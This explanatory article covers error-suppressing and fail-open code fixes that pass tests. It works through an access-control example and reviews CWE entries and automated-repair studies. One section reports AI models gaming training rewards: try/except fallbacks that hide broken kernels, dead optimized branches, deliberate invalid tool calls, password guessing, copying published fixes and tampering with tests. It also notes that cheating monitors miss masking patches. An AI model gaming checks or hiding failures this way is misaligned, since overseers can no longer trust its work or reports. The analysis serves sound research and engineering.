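# Error suppression and fail-open behavior in test-passing code fixes

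## What it means for a fix to hide an error

A masking patch is a change to a program that removes a visible error, such as a crash or a warning, but leaves its cause in place. Programmers write such patches under deadline, and automated repair tools and language models generate them too. Usually the main evidence that a fix works is that the program's tests pass, and a masking patch can pass them all. The harm depends on what the program does once the error no longer stops it. It may show a slightly old weather forecast, or it may give a stranger access to a confidential file.

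### How programs signal failure

A program consists largely of functions, named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result to the code that called them. Sometimes a function cannot produce its result, for example because a file is missing or another computer does not respond. In older languages such as C, the function usually signals this by returning an error code, a number like -1 that the caller has to check for. A function can also return null (`None` in Python), a special value that means "nothing here". Code that uses null as a real result, without checking for it first, generally crashes.

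A caller can ignore an error code or a null and keep running, but an exception that it ignores will stop it. When a function raises an exception, normal execution stops at that line and control jumps back through the chain of callers until it reaches a handler, a block of code that catches exceptions of that type. If there is no handler, the program stops with an error message, although on a web server usually only the one request fails.

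Many masking patches catch an exception and return a *fallback value*, or add a *guard* to avoid the exception. A fallback value is a substitute, such as an empty list or a zero, that a function returns when it cannot get the real result. A guard is a condition placed before an operation so that the program skips the operation when it would fail. Both are common in ordinary code. They become *error suppression* when the code catches or avoids an error without reporting it to the rest of the program or to the people who operate it. The usual consequence is a *silent failure*, a run that appears to succeed but produces a wrong or missing result.

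A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the main program and check what happens. The *test oracle* is whatever determines whether each run was acceptable. Often it is an assertion, a line stating a condition that must hold. It can also be a crash detector or, for a security flaw, a replay of the *proof-of-concept input* known to trigger the vulnerability. A *plausible patch* is one that passes every automated check anyone runs on it, whether or not it is correct.

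### A crash and three tests

Suppose a company keeps its documents on one server and the lists of who may read them on another, the policy store. Documents that nobody has restricted have no policy, and the company wants those open to all staff. Two Python functions decide who gets in:

```python
def load_policy(doc_id):
    try:
        return store.get(doc_id)     # None if the document has no policy
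    except StoreDown:
        return None                  # None again if the store is down

def can_read(user, doc_id):
    policy = load_policy(doc_id)
    return user in policy.readers    # crashes when policy is None
```

One day the policy store goes down, every request crashes, and somebody writes a test for the outage to go with the two tests that already exist:

```python
def test_permitted_user():
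    save_policy("plan", readers=["ana"])
    assert can_read("ana", "plan")

def test_forbidden_user():
    save_policy("plan", readers=["ana"])
    assert not can_read("ben", "plan")

def test_outage():
    save_policy("plan", readers=["ana"])
    with store_down():               # simulate the outage
        can_read("ben", "plan")      # passes if nothing is raised
```

The outage test fails because `None` has no attribute `readers`. The error occurs on the last line of `can_read`, but the defect is in `load_policy`, which catches the outage and returns `None`, the same value that stands for a document without a policy. Its caller therefore can't tell a broken store from a public document. Public documents cause the same crash even when the store is working, but none of the three tests covers that case. No code change can prevent every outage, but a programmer can fix the confusion between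 the two meanings of `None`.

The crash has one thing in its favor. Ben, who has no right to the document, does not get it.

### Four patches that pass all three tests

The bluntest patch wraps the whole decision in a handler and lets everybody in when anything goes wrong:

```python
def can_read(user, doc_id):
    try:
        policy = load_policy(doc_id)
        return user in policy.readers
    except Exception:
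        return True
```

While the store is up, the code still lets Ana in and keeps Ben out. During an outage, the handler catches the error, so the third test passes too, but Ben can also read the plan. `Exception` covers nearly every error a Python program can raise, so any later mistake that raises an error inside the `try` block will also grant access in cases the tests don't cover.

A more thoughtful-looking patch gives the null a meaning:

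```python
def can_read(user, doc_id):
    policy = load_policy(doc_id)
    if policy is None:
        return True                  # no policy, so no restrictions
    return user in policy.readers
```

The comment is true for public documents, and a reviewer who knows the company's rule might well approve this fix. During an outage, though, every document in the company appears to have no policy.

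A programmer can get the same behavior from a guard that skips the check when there is nothing to check against:

```python
def can_read(user, doc_id):
    policy = load_policy(doc_id)
    if policy is not None and user not in policy.readers:
        return False
    return True
```

This gives the same answer for every input as treating null as "no restrictions", but it is harder to spot in review because no line explicitly grants access to anyone when the policy is missing.

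The last of the four reaches for an older policy, or an empty one if the program has never read a policy for that document:

```python
last_seen = {}

def can_read(user, doc_id):
    policy = load_policy(doc_id) or last_seen.get(doc_id, EMPTY_POLICY)
    last_seen[doc_id] = policy
    return user in policy.readers
```

An old policy still lets in someone the company removed from the list an hour ago, while the empty one keeps everyone out, including Ana. Keeping copies of recent policies is a reasonable design if the copies expire and someone is told about the outage, but here the copies never expire and no one is told.

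All four leave `load_policy` exactly as it was.

### Two patches that report the outage

It takes one more line to refuse the request and leave a record:

```python
def can_read(user, doc_id):
    policy = load_policy(doc_id)
    if policy is None:
        log.error("no policy for %s, access refused", doc_id)
        return False
    return user in policy.readers
```

This change is safe but incomplete. It locks staff out of public documents, and the log entry is the same whether the store is down or the document never had a policy. Expert raters who sort patches by hand would call it a *symptom fix* because it stops the observed failure without repairing the defect. It is not a masking patch, because operators can still find the error.

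A *root-cause fix* repairs the defect from which the failure arises, which here means letting the outage reach the caller as an outage:

```python
def load_policy(doc_id):
    return store.get(doc_id)         # StoreDown now reaches the caller

def can_read(user, doc_id):
    try:
        policy = load_policy(doc_id)
    except StoreDown:
        log.error("policy store down, refused %s on %s", user, doc_id)
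        return False
    if policy is None:
        return True                  # no policy exists: open to all staff
    return user in policy.readers
```

Apart from the comment, the two lines that begin `if policy is None` are the same two that let Ben in earlier. They are correct here because `None` now has only one meaning. Masking patches therefore can't always be recognized by their text alone, since whether these lines are a security hole or intended behavior depends on a different function.

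### Suppression and fail-open are separate faults

A program is *fail-open* if it acts as if a check had succeeded when it could not complete the check. It is *fail-closed* if it refuses the action instead. Either kind of program may or may not report that it could not complete the check, which makes four combinations. The example covers all four if we add a variant of the catch-all patch that writes a log entry just before `return True`.

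| Version of the code | Ben's request during an outage | What the operators learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Crashes, no document | A crash involving a null |
| Catch everything and allow | Granted | Nothing |
| Null as "no restrictions" | Granted | Nothing |
| Guard around the check | Granted | Nothing |
| Old policy reused | Depends on the last policy read | Nothing |
| Empty policy substituted | Refused | Nothing |
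| Catch everything, log, allow | Granted | An error involving a null |
| Refuse and report | Refused | A policy is missing, cause unknown |
| Outage kept apart from "no policy" | Refused | The store is down |

Substituting an empty policy suppresses the error without failing open. The documents are safe, but Ana sees the same refusal as a forbidden user, and if support staff check the policy after the store has recovered, they may find her name on it when she complains. Logging the error and then allowing the request fails open without suppressing the error. An operator who reads the log can restore the store within minutes, but until then anyone can read any document.

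The distinction affects what a test must check. If the outage test also asserted that Ben gets no access, it would reject the catch-all patch, the null-as-public patch and the guard. The empty policy would still pass, and only a test that checks for the error report would catch it.

### Fail-safe defaults

Security engineers preferred failing closed to failing open long before anyone automated patch writing. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for systems that control access to stored information. One, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, nobody has access by default, and the system identifies the conditions under which somebody does.

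They argue that every mechanism will contain some errors, and that its design affects which ones people notice. If it works by granting permission, an error tends to refuse somebody who should have had access, and that person soon complains. If it works by exclusion, an error tends to admit somebody who should have been kept out, which may go unnoticed because ordinary users seldom try to access what should be off limits.

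The guard patch makes a small change that turns a rule for granting access into a rule for refusing it. The original line grants access if the user's name is on the list, while the guarded version refuses access only if there is a list and the name is not on it. The two versions give the same result for every request as long as the store is up and the document has a policy.

Even the root-cause fix can be criticized by this standard, because it treats a document with no policy as public. If an author forgets to write a policy, the whole staff can read the document. A stricter design would require each public document to have a policy that makes it public. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer who violates one should review the decision and be able to justify it. The company might be able to justify treating documents without a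 policy as public, but probably not letting everyone in because a server is down.

### The catalogue entries

Two reference lists name these faults, and scanners and security reports use those names. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring kinds of software and hardware flaws that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. Version 5.0 came out on October 28, 2026, and contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

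The broadest relevant entry is CWE-755, MITRE's *Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions*, which covers a product that "does not handle or incorrectly handles an exceptional condition". Three of the several narrower entries under it apply to the policy example.

The original loader, which catches the outage and does nothing about it, fits MITRE's *CWE-390*, which covers a product that "detects a specific error, but takes no actions to handle the error". One of the entry's examples is a Java function that reads a file and whose exception handler contains only the comment "do nothing, but catch so it'll compile". When the file is missing, the function returns null and its caller has to discover that, which is how the crash in `can_read` happened. The entry's suggested remedies are to fix the problem and try again, to alert the user and continue, or to alert the user and shut down cleanly,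 so it allows a program to continue after an error if the user is told.

MITRE's *CWE-396* covers overly broad exception handlers. Its example replaces three handlers, which catch different kinds of exception but write the same log message, with a single handler for `Exception`. The entry marks the single handler as bad even though it still logs. It also catches null-pointer errors, which the programmer never meant it to do. If the code it wraps later begins to raise a new kind of exception that needs different treatment, the compiler will no longer point that out. Breadth is therefore a separate fault from silence, and the catch-all patch has both.

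The entry for fail-open behavior is MITRE's *CWE-636*, named "Not Failing Securely" since version 5.0, with "Failing Open" as an alternate term. It describes a product whose design makes it "fall back to a state that is less secure than other options" when it encounters an error. This covers more than treating a failed check as a success. It also includes a program that falls back to the weakest available encryption, and a network switch that starts broadcasting everyone's traffic to every port once its address table overflows. The entry traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down. The person who patches `can_read` so that staff can keep working during an outage has the same understandable motive.

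MITRE's *CWE-754* covers an earlier mistake, in which a program does not properly check for a rare condition. One of its examples closely resembles the reused policy. A program reads each user's file in turn into the same block of memory, assumes that every file is exactly one kilobyte long, and ignores the count of bytes it actually read. If one user's file is shorter, the rest of the block still holds the previous user's data, and the program treats that data as the new user's without crashing.

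In the same entry, MITRE rejects the argument that a program that runs out of memory may as well crash. It gives three reasons: the program might have been able to free some memory and continue, a sudden crash can leave an operation half finished, and the programmer loses the chance to record why the failure happened. When a program has to fail, MITRE advises making sure that it "fails gracefully (fails closed)". By this reasoning, the original crash in the policy function was worth fixing, even though it kept Ben out.

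MITRE itself has had trouble keeping these faults apart. Its *CWE-391*, "Unchecked Error Condition", was an active entry for years until version 5.0 deprecated it. The entry had merged three older taxonomies that described different faults: an empty handler, where the program detects the error and then drops it; an unchecked return value; and an uncaught exception. Analysts filed vulnerabilities under CWE-391 for any of these reasons, so old counts of its cases mix programs that hid an error with programs that crashed on one.

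The other list is the Top 10 of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks the main security risks in web applications. The 2025 edition added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" as its tenth entry, A10:2025. The trade site SecurityWeek describes it as covering failing open, improper error handling, logical errors and other problems under abnormal conditions. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) explains that an application can fall into the category by not preventing an unusual situation, not identifying it while it happens, or responding to it badly or not at all. In the policy example, the loader identifies the outage but discards the information, and the catch-all patch then produces the bad response.

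MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the 24 CWE entries that OWASP mapped to the category, including CWE-390, 396, 636, 754 and 755. The list also includes the entries for uncaught exceptions and null-pointer crashes, so A10 covers both programs that crash and programs that keep running after an error. MITRE notes that some of the mapped entries are too abstract for the purpose and plans to work with OWASP on improving them.

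OWASP built the 2025 list partly from test data. In an explanation quoted by SecurityWeek, it says it asked for the number of applications with at least one instance of each weakness. Because these data are counts of applications, they give no rate for patches. They also would not show much of what a masking patch does. If a programmer replaces the null crash in `can_read` with a handler that lets everyone in, the patch removes one A10 weakness and adds another, so the application stays in the category.

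## Why a patch that hides the error can pass every test

A crash fails almost any test that triggers it, even if the test's author never thought about crashes, because an uncaught exception stops the test. But a wrong return value goes unnoticed unless the test has an assertion about that value. The outage test in the policy example has no such assertion, so it passes whether a patch replaces the crash with `True` or `False`.

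In the extreme case, a test suite runs a method (a function that belongs to an object) but checks none of its effects. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) calls such a method pseudo-tested. In the paper's example, a test calls a method that should update a version number but never checks the number, so a programmer could delete the method's whole body without failing a test. `can_read` is not pseudo-tested, because two tests check its answers while the store is up. The paper calls methods like this "required" rather than "tested", because the suite may still leave some of their behavior unspecified. Here, the tests don't specify what `can_read` should do during an outage.

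### The argument in numbers

Suppose a tool proposes patches for a bug and a script accepts the first one that passes every test. All the figures in this example are invented. Of the proposals, 30% are correct, 20% are masking patches and 50% are wrong in some other way, mostly because the crash is still there. A correct patch passes with probability 0.9, a masking patch with probability 0.8 and any other wrong patch with probability 0.02. To get the share of masking patches among those that pass, multiply each kind's share by its pass rate and divide by the total:

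```
masking share = (0.20 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.02)
              = 0.16 / 0.44
              ≈ 36%
```

By the same calculation, about 61% of the accepted patches are correct, double the share among the proposed patches. The tests raise the share by removing patches that visibly don't work, so masking patches go from 29% of the bad proposals to 94% of the bad patches that are accepted.

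A failure-path test triggers the failure and checks what the program does next, for example that Ben gets no document during an outage. Suppose adding one lowers the pass rate for masking patches to 0.2. Some, like the empty policy, would still pass. About 84% of the accepted patches would then be correct and 13% would be masking.

Suppose that for a hard bug, only 2% of the proposals are correct, 20% are masking and 78% are otherwise wrong. Each attempt has a 19% chance of passing the original tests, so a tool that tries once usually finds no passing patch. A tool that can try ten times has an 88% chance of finding one, but 83% of the passing patches are masking.

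| Invented example | Correct | Masking | Otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug, all proposals | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Ordinary bug, accepted | 61% | 36% | 2% |
| Ordinary bug, accepted with a failure-path test | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Hard bug, all proposals | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| Hard bug, accepted | 9% | 83% | 8% |
| Hard bug, accepted with a failure-path test | 24% | 54% | 21% |

For a single bug, retrying makes a passing patch more likely but doesn't change the odds that a passing patch is correct. Across a mix of ordinary and hard bugs, retrying lowers the share of accepted patches that are correct. If half the bugs are hard and the tool gets one attempt at each bug, 45% of accepted patches are correct. If it retries every bug until a patch passes, only 35% are correct, because each hard bug that would have stayed open now gets a patch, usually one that hides the error.

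### An experiment with retries

For *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short Python functions, kept those that passed the ordinary tests of two benchmarks, and then checked them with much larger hidden test suites. The share of false positives, solutions that pass the ordinary tests but fail the larger suite, rose with the number of attempts. They attribute this to models solving the easy tasks within a few tries, which leaves the hard tasks, where false positives are more common. For some weaker models, even the solutions that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

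They also weighed the harm of false positives against the benefit of correct solutions. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. In the invented example, accepting a passing patch for the ordinary bug is worthwhile as long as the harm from a bad patch is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a good one. The failure-path test raises that limit to 5.4. For the hard bug with the original tests, the limit is 0.1, so low that almost nobody would accept a passing patch.

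The experiment supports the arithmetic of filtering but provides little evidence about masking patches, because the models wrote new functions and repaired nothing. When Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives by hand, they found ordinary logic errors, mishandled edge cases and slow code. The rise with retries was steep for one Llama model and gradual for the Code Llama family, and they couldn't explain the difference. More tests don't always penalize suppression, either. On one task, solutions failed because they raised an error on an empty list when the benchmark expected them to return an empty list.

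### Where the argument breaks down

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that nobody reads the patch before accepting it, and that masking patches pass nearly as often as correct ones. The last assumption is false for many bugs. If a function that adds up invoices crashes on a blank row, the test for the fix will probably check the total, and a patch that returns zero will fail. A patch that suppresses an exception will also fail if the test expects that exception. The argument is strongest when the test comes directly from a crash report or a replayed attack input and checks only that the program doesn't crash.

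*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warns that unit tests can reject good code as well as accept bad code. If the ordinary bug's correct patches passed only half the time, masking patches would slightly outnumber them among those accepted. Patches are also not independent when a coding agent reads the test output and revises its work. The agent might find the cause that way, or it might give up after three failures and add a handler.

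The share of masking patches among the proposals matters as much as their pass rate. If masking patches made up 2% of the proposals for the ordinary bug instead of 20%, and other wrong patches replaced the rest, 90% of the accepted patches would be correct and 5% would be masking.

### Rewards for passing tests

Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it code that people wrote. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, complained in a post that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed reinforcement learning, though he said he didn't know what the laboratories do during that stage.

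The selection argument also applies to training a model when the score is whether the tests pass. Suppose a developer trains a model on its own passing patches for the hard bug, and the model learns to reproduce that mix exactly. After one round it proposes 83% masking patches, and after two rounds 89%. Correct patches pass slightly more often, so they would outnumber masking patches after about 20 rounds. If both kinds passed equally often, correct patches would never catch up. Stroebl and colleagues raise a related worry about developers who build training sets from whatever passes a test.

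The most direct evidence comes from *Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, with a reward for correct output and speed. The model wrapped a broken kernel in a `try` block whose handler called the PyTorch implementation the kernel was supposed to replace. The output was correct, so even a thorough assertion about values would have passed. The handler also printed a message that the custom kernel had failed to compile, but this evidently didn't affect the score. The researchers then gave zero reward to any kernel containing `try` or `except`. That rule is workable for kernels, but it would reject the root-cause fix for `can_read` because that fix contains a handler.

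*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists a similar behavior among six ways its model gamed the reward. The model wrote an optimized branch that never ran, so the program always fell back to the standard version. Both papers show that a fallback that hides a failure can earn this kind of reward. Neither example involves repairing a bug, and showing that training made the behavior more common would require counting how often it occurred before and after training.

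Rewards that give partial credit can also favor error suppression. With an all-or-nothing reward and a good assertion, a crash and a wrong answer both score zero, so suppressing the error gains nothing. But a model learns slowly if nearly every attempt scores zero. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) points out that a program which computes its answer but forgets to print it would get the same zero as one with a syntax error. Its reward therefore gives partial credit for valid syntax, for running without a crash and for producing output. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) sets a fixed penalty for code that doesn't compile and scales the penalty for wrong outputs by the share of tests passed. Both are sensible ways to help a model learn, but credit for running without a crash ranks a program that prints a made-up default above one that stops and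 reports an error.

### What laboratories report about training

AI laboratories now write a good deal about reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. In code repair, most of the cheating they describe is different from hiding the error. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a recurring problem called solution leakage, in which the agent finds the published fix and copies it. In one case, an agent assigned to correct a misleading error message in the astronomy library Astropy downloaded the already repaired file.

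*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, adds two more shortcuts, tampering with the tests and overfitting to the visible ones. It distinguishes such shortcuts from ordinary false positives, which come from incomplete tests. Most masking patches would count as ordinary false positives. An agent can read the code, edit the right file, run the tests and produce a masking patch without doing anything a monitor for cheating would flag.

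The classifier rates in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, also don't measure error suppression. One classifier looked for episodes in which the model sought answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials and earned reward for it. It flagged about 0.06% of training episodes on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Another looked for final reports that contradict what the model did, and flagged 0.18% on a shared set of tasks. A third covered misuse of credentials. A model can mask an error and accurately report "I added error handling so the function no longer crashes", which doesn't contradict what it did.

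Anthropic describes one case in which training rewarded a model for working around a failed step. Some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and the model earned reward by guessing common ones. When Anthropic tested for this in other environments, every model it tried guessed credentials in every run. This suggests that a shortcut learned on a few tasks can spread widely, but the comparison is incomplete because it lacks a model that had never received such rewards.

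OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a recommended prompt for its coding model that says "No broad catches or silent defaults", forbids "success-shaped fallbacks", and asks for a fix to the root cause, not only a symptom. OpenAI probably added these instructions because it had seen models suppress errors, but the guide includes no rate or explanation. Other instructions in the prompt conflict with these by telling the model to make reasonable assumptions, deliver working code and avoid ending on a question unless it is truly stuck. Someone patching `can_read` without knowing what `None` means could reasonably assume that no policy means no restrictions.

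### Human approval as the reward

Many models also learn from people's ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes that the habit of hiding errors comes from this training. Under his Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis, raters mark a program down heavily when it crashes but may not notice when it returns a degraded or wrong result, so over many ratings the model learns to write code that keeps running after a failure. The code loses what he calls failure truthfulness, meaning that a system's "observable outputs accurately represent its internal success or failure state". In his example, a function fails to save some data, logs a warning and still returns "ok" to its caller.

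Parris's main evidence is that files attributed to AI contain more of these patterns than files written by people. This fits his hypothesis, but it would also fit any other cause that affects models more than people, including rewards from automated tests. He also had a language model review three files, and the model passed 17 of the 22 checks that his rule-based scanner had failed. He interprets this as the same tendency to suppress errors, this time in review. The model may equally be a careless reviewer, or the scanner may flag harmless code. Parris himself cautions that not every flagged pattern is a defect.

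Jamie Twiss, who tested how successive models respond to an error caused by missing data, suspects that coding assistants learn from whether users accept their code, and that inexperienced users accept anything that runs. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, does turn user interactions into rewards for training its Composer model, and daily.dev's summary of the company's post says that a new version ships every five hours. Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That is probably true of failures they see. But in a recipe from *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, in the documentation for the reinforcement learning framework RLinf, the editor records a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab and as rejected if ten seconds pass without it. The code may not have run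 at all by then, and is even less likely to have run during an outage.

Composer did learn to exploit the way its training treated errors, but by producing errors rather than hiding them. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, and the model began to make invalid calls on purpose to avoid a bad score. This is good evidence that a model's handling of errors depends on how training penalizes them, but it doesn't show that user approval teaches a model to hide exceptions.

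### Imitation and missing context

Models may pick up some of this habit without being rewarded for it. People also write silent handlers, like the one in MITRE's file-reading example, and the human-written files in Parris's comparison contain them, so a model that has learned to predict code will have learned to predict these handlers too. Its training data will also include plenty of good defensive code, in which a fallback value is correct for reasons explained in another file, and the model may copy that pattern into places where those reasons don't apply.

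A model may also lack the information it needs. If it is given the crash and the text of `can_read` but not `load_policy`, nothing in its input shows that `None` can mean an outage. A careful programmer with the same evidence might add the same guard. If missing information is the cause, showing the model the loader or telling it what a null means should remove most of the masking patches, whereas a habit that came from rewards should partly persist.

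To tell whether models learn to write masking patches from human code or from feedback training, researchers would need to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after feedback training. Both would patch the same crashes with the same surrounding code. If the base model wrote about as many masking patches, human code would be the more likely source, while a large increase after training would suggest that the rewards were responsible. Parris lists such a controlled comparison among the most important next steps, to move his hypothesis from observation to "direct experimental proof". The comparison would work best if the models completed partly written functions, since a base model follows instructions poorly and might fail to produce a patch for that reason alone.

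## Experiments with repair tools that predate language models

The automatic repair tools of the early 2010s had little besides tests to separate good patches from bad ones, so their output shows the effect of selecting patches by tests, with few other influences. The tools are now obsolete, but papers that re-examined their patches showed that removing part of a broken program can often make it pass its tests.

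### How the tools work

Most of these tools use *generate-and-validate repair*. The user supplies a program and a test suite with at least one failing test. The tool runs the tests and records which statements each test executes. A statement is suspicious if failing tests execute it and passing tests mostly don't. The tool then makes small changes to the most suspicious statements, for example deleting one, copying in a line from elsewhere in the program or adding a condition. It runs the tests on each resulting candidate patch and keeps those that pass, often stopping at the first.

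In the policy example, the first step would work well. Only the outage test reaches the exception handler in `load_policy`, so the tool would rank the line that contains the defect as the most suspicious. Removing that handler is half of the root-cause fix, but half a fix earns nothing: `StoreDown` now escapes from `can_read`, and the outage test still fails. A tool that makes one small edit at a time would move on to the line that crashes and could put a guard around it:

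```python
def can_read(user, doc_id):
    policy = load_policy(doc_id)
    if policy is not None:
        return user in policy.readers
```

All three tests pass. During an outage the function ends without returning anything, so the caller gets `None` and treats it as a refusal. This keeps Ben out, but it also locks out Ana, and nobody learns that the store is down.

### What the reported fixes turned out to be

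GenProg, RSRepair and AE were prominent repair tools that predate language models. GenProg uses a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidate patches from those that pass the most tests. RSRepair picks similar edits at random, and AE searches in a fixed order. GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of a shared set of 105 bugs in large C programs, and AE's reported repairing 54. RSRepair's developers reported repairing all 24 bugs they tried.

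In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. They call a patch plausible only if it gives the correct output for every input in the test suite, which is stricter than the check the tools had used.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible and equivalent to one deletion |
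|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired two bugs between them.

Most of the 414 GenProg patches failed even the existing tests, but GenProg accepted them because the test scripts checked very little. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, with zero meaning that all went well. For the PHP interpreter, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. If the patch made the interpreter crash, the script crashed too, and the test harness was fail-open because GenProg counted the crash as a pass.

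The last column counts patches that are equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`, however complicated they look. These make up 163 of the 181 plausible patches, or 90%. Qi and colleagues classified the edits by what they removed, not by whether an error stayed hidden, and for a few bugs a deletion was the correct fix, so 90% is not the rate of masking patches. But the typical case they describe is close to masking, because one test exposes a bug in a feature, no other test uses that feature, and the patch removes the code that the test was exercising.

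Some of the generated patches removed safety checks. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the memory reserved for it. One test made the check fire when it shouldn't, and no test covered a case where it should. The patches removed the check, which reopened CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run code of their choice. In the compiler fbc, the patches removed an overcautious check that prevented the program from writing past the end of a block of memory.

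Other patches left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files, or stopped a program from freeing memory, which replaces an immediate error with a slow memory leak. The web server lighttpd would not start when its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patches let it start anyway. Qi and colleagues list this change as a possible benefit, since the server at least runs.

They also tested whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches. They repaired the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added tests for those two bugs, it produced none. The stronger tests ruled out wrong patches, but GenProg could rarely have built a correct one, because only three of the bugs had a correct patch that its edits could produce.

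### A tool that only removes code

Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, which can only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate searches were contributing. Kali deletes a statement or block, forces an `if` to always take the same branch, or inserts an early `return` that gives back zero, -1 or null where a value is needed. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, the same totals as AE. GenProg found plausible patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2. RSRepair's totals were 10 and 2, but its results cover only 24 bugs, and Qi and colleagues examined at most five of its patches per bug.

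Kali would fail on `can_read` because each of its edits there either denies Ana access or grants Ben access while the store is up, and the two older tests catch both errors. Removal succeeds only where the tests don't check the removed behavior, and Qi and colleagues expect it to work less well with more thorough test suites.

However, for 13 of the 24 bugs that Kali patched incorrectly, it changed the same line that the developers changed in their fix. Qi and colleagues therefore suggest using its patches as clues about where a bug is.

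The pattern also appeared in Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes Java reimplementations of GenProg and Kali. Qi and colleagues cite its finding that, of 42 plausible patches from these two tools and a third, Nopol, only 8 were undoubtedly correct when analyzed by hand. Only one person judged each patch, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### How many wrong patches pass for each correct one

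A natural response to these results was to give the tools more kinds of edits, so that correct patches would at least be among the candidates. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured the effect of doing this in two newer tools, SPR and Prophet. They used only the 69 entries of the same benchmark that were real bugs, because the other 36 were deliberate changes to what a program does. Both tools can guard a statement with a condition that compares a variable with a value it had during the failing test, such as `policy is not None` in the policy example.

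For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For the other 24, Long and Rinard let the tools run for up to twelve hours and examined every patch that passed the tests. With its standard settings, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for bugs outside PHP, of which 7 were correct. For the PHP bugs it found 285, of which 18 were correct, which is still about 15 wrong patches for each correct one. Long and Rinard attribute the higher proportion of correct patches for PHP to its 8,471 tests, about ten times as many as any other program in the set.

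These ratios probably overstate the variety of wrong patches. When Long and Rinard allowed conditions with "less than" and "greater than" and comparisons between two variables, the number of passing patches outside PHP rose from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from 7 to 6. Many of the added patches are probably different ways of writing nearly the same condition.

The chance that a user receives a wrong patch also depends on the order of the search. Prophet ranks its candidates with a statistical model trained on patches that people wrote. With the standard settings, a correct patch was available for 19 bugs, and it was the first to pass for 15 of them. The widest search raised the number of bugs with an available correct patch to 24, but a correct patch was the first to pass for only 6. A wrong patch passed before a correct one for 11 bugs, up from 4, and the twelve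 hours ran out before any patch passed for 7 bugs, up from 2.

### Banning the suspicious edits

If bad patches tend to look alike, a tool could refuse to make them. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, read the wrong patches that GenProg and SPR had produced and drew up seven forbidden edits. Four of them concern checks and early exits:

- deleting a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or a call to a function with "error" in its name
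- deleting an `if` statement or a loop
- inserting a `return` or a jump that skips the code after it
- adding a condition that is always true or always false

GenProg deleted `if` statements in 28% of its wrong patches. In 39% of its wrong patches, SPR added a condition that could never be true, which disables the code behind it without deleting it.

Some of their examples are plain error suppression. A libtiff tool printed "Not a PPM file" and exited when given the wrong kind of image. GenProg deleted the exit, so the tool printed the error and kept processing the file. This is the log-and-allow combination from the policy example. In PHP, SPR inserted a conditional `return` just before the line that reports an uninitialized string offset. Another GenProg patch for libtiff deleted the assignment that signaled an operation's failure to its caller.

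Tan and colleagues then built the bans into both tools and ran them on 86 bugs, including 49 from a second benchmark they had not used to draw up the list. On those 49, the bans cut SPR's output from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 removed patches were wrong. Over both benchmarks, the bans removed about 40% of GenProg's candidates and 28% of SPR's. When the tools still produced the same patch, GenProg found it about 1.4 times as fast and SPR about 1.7 times as fast.

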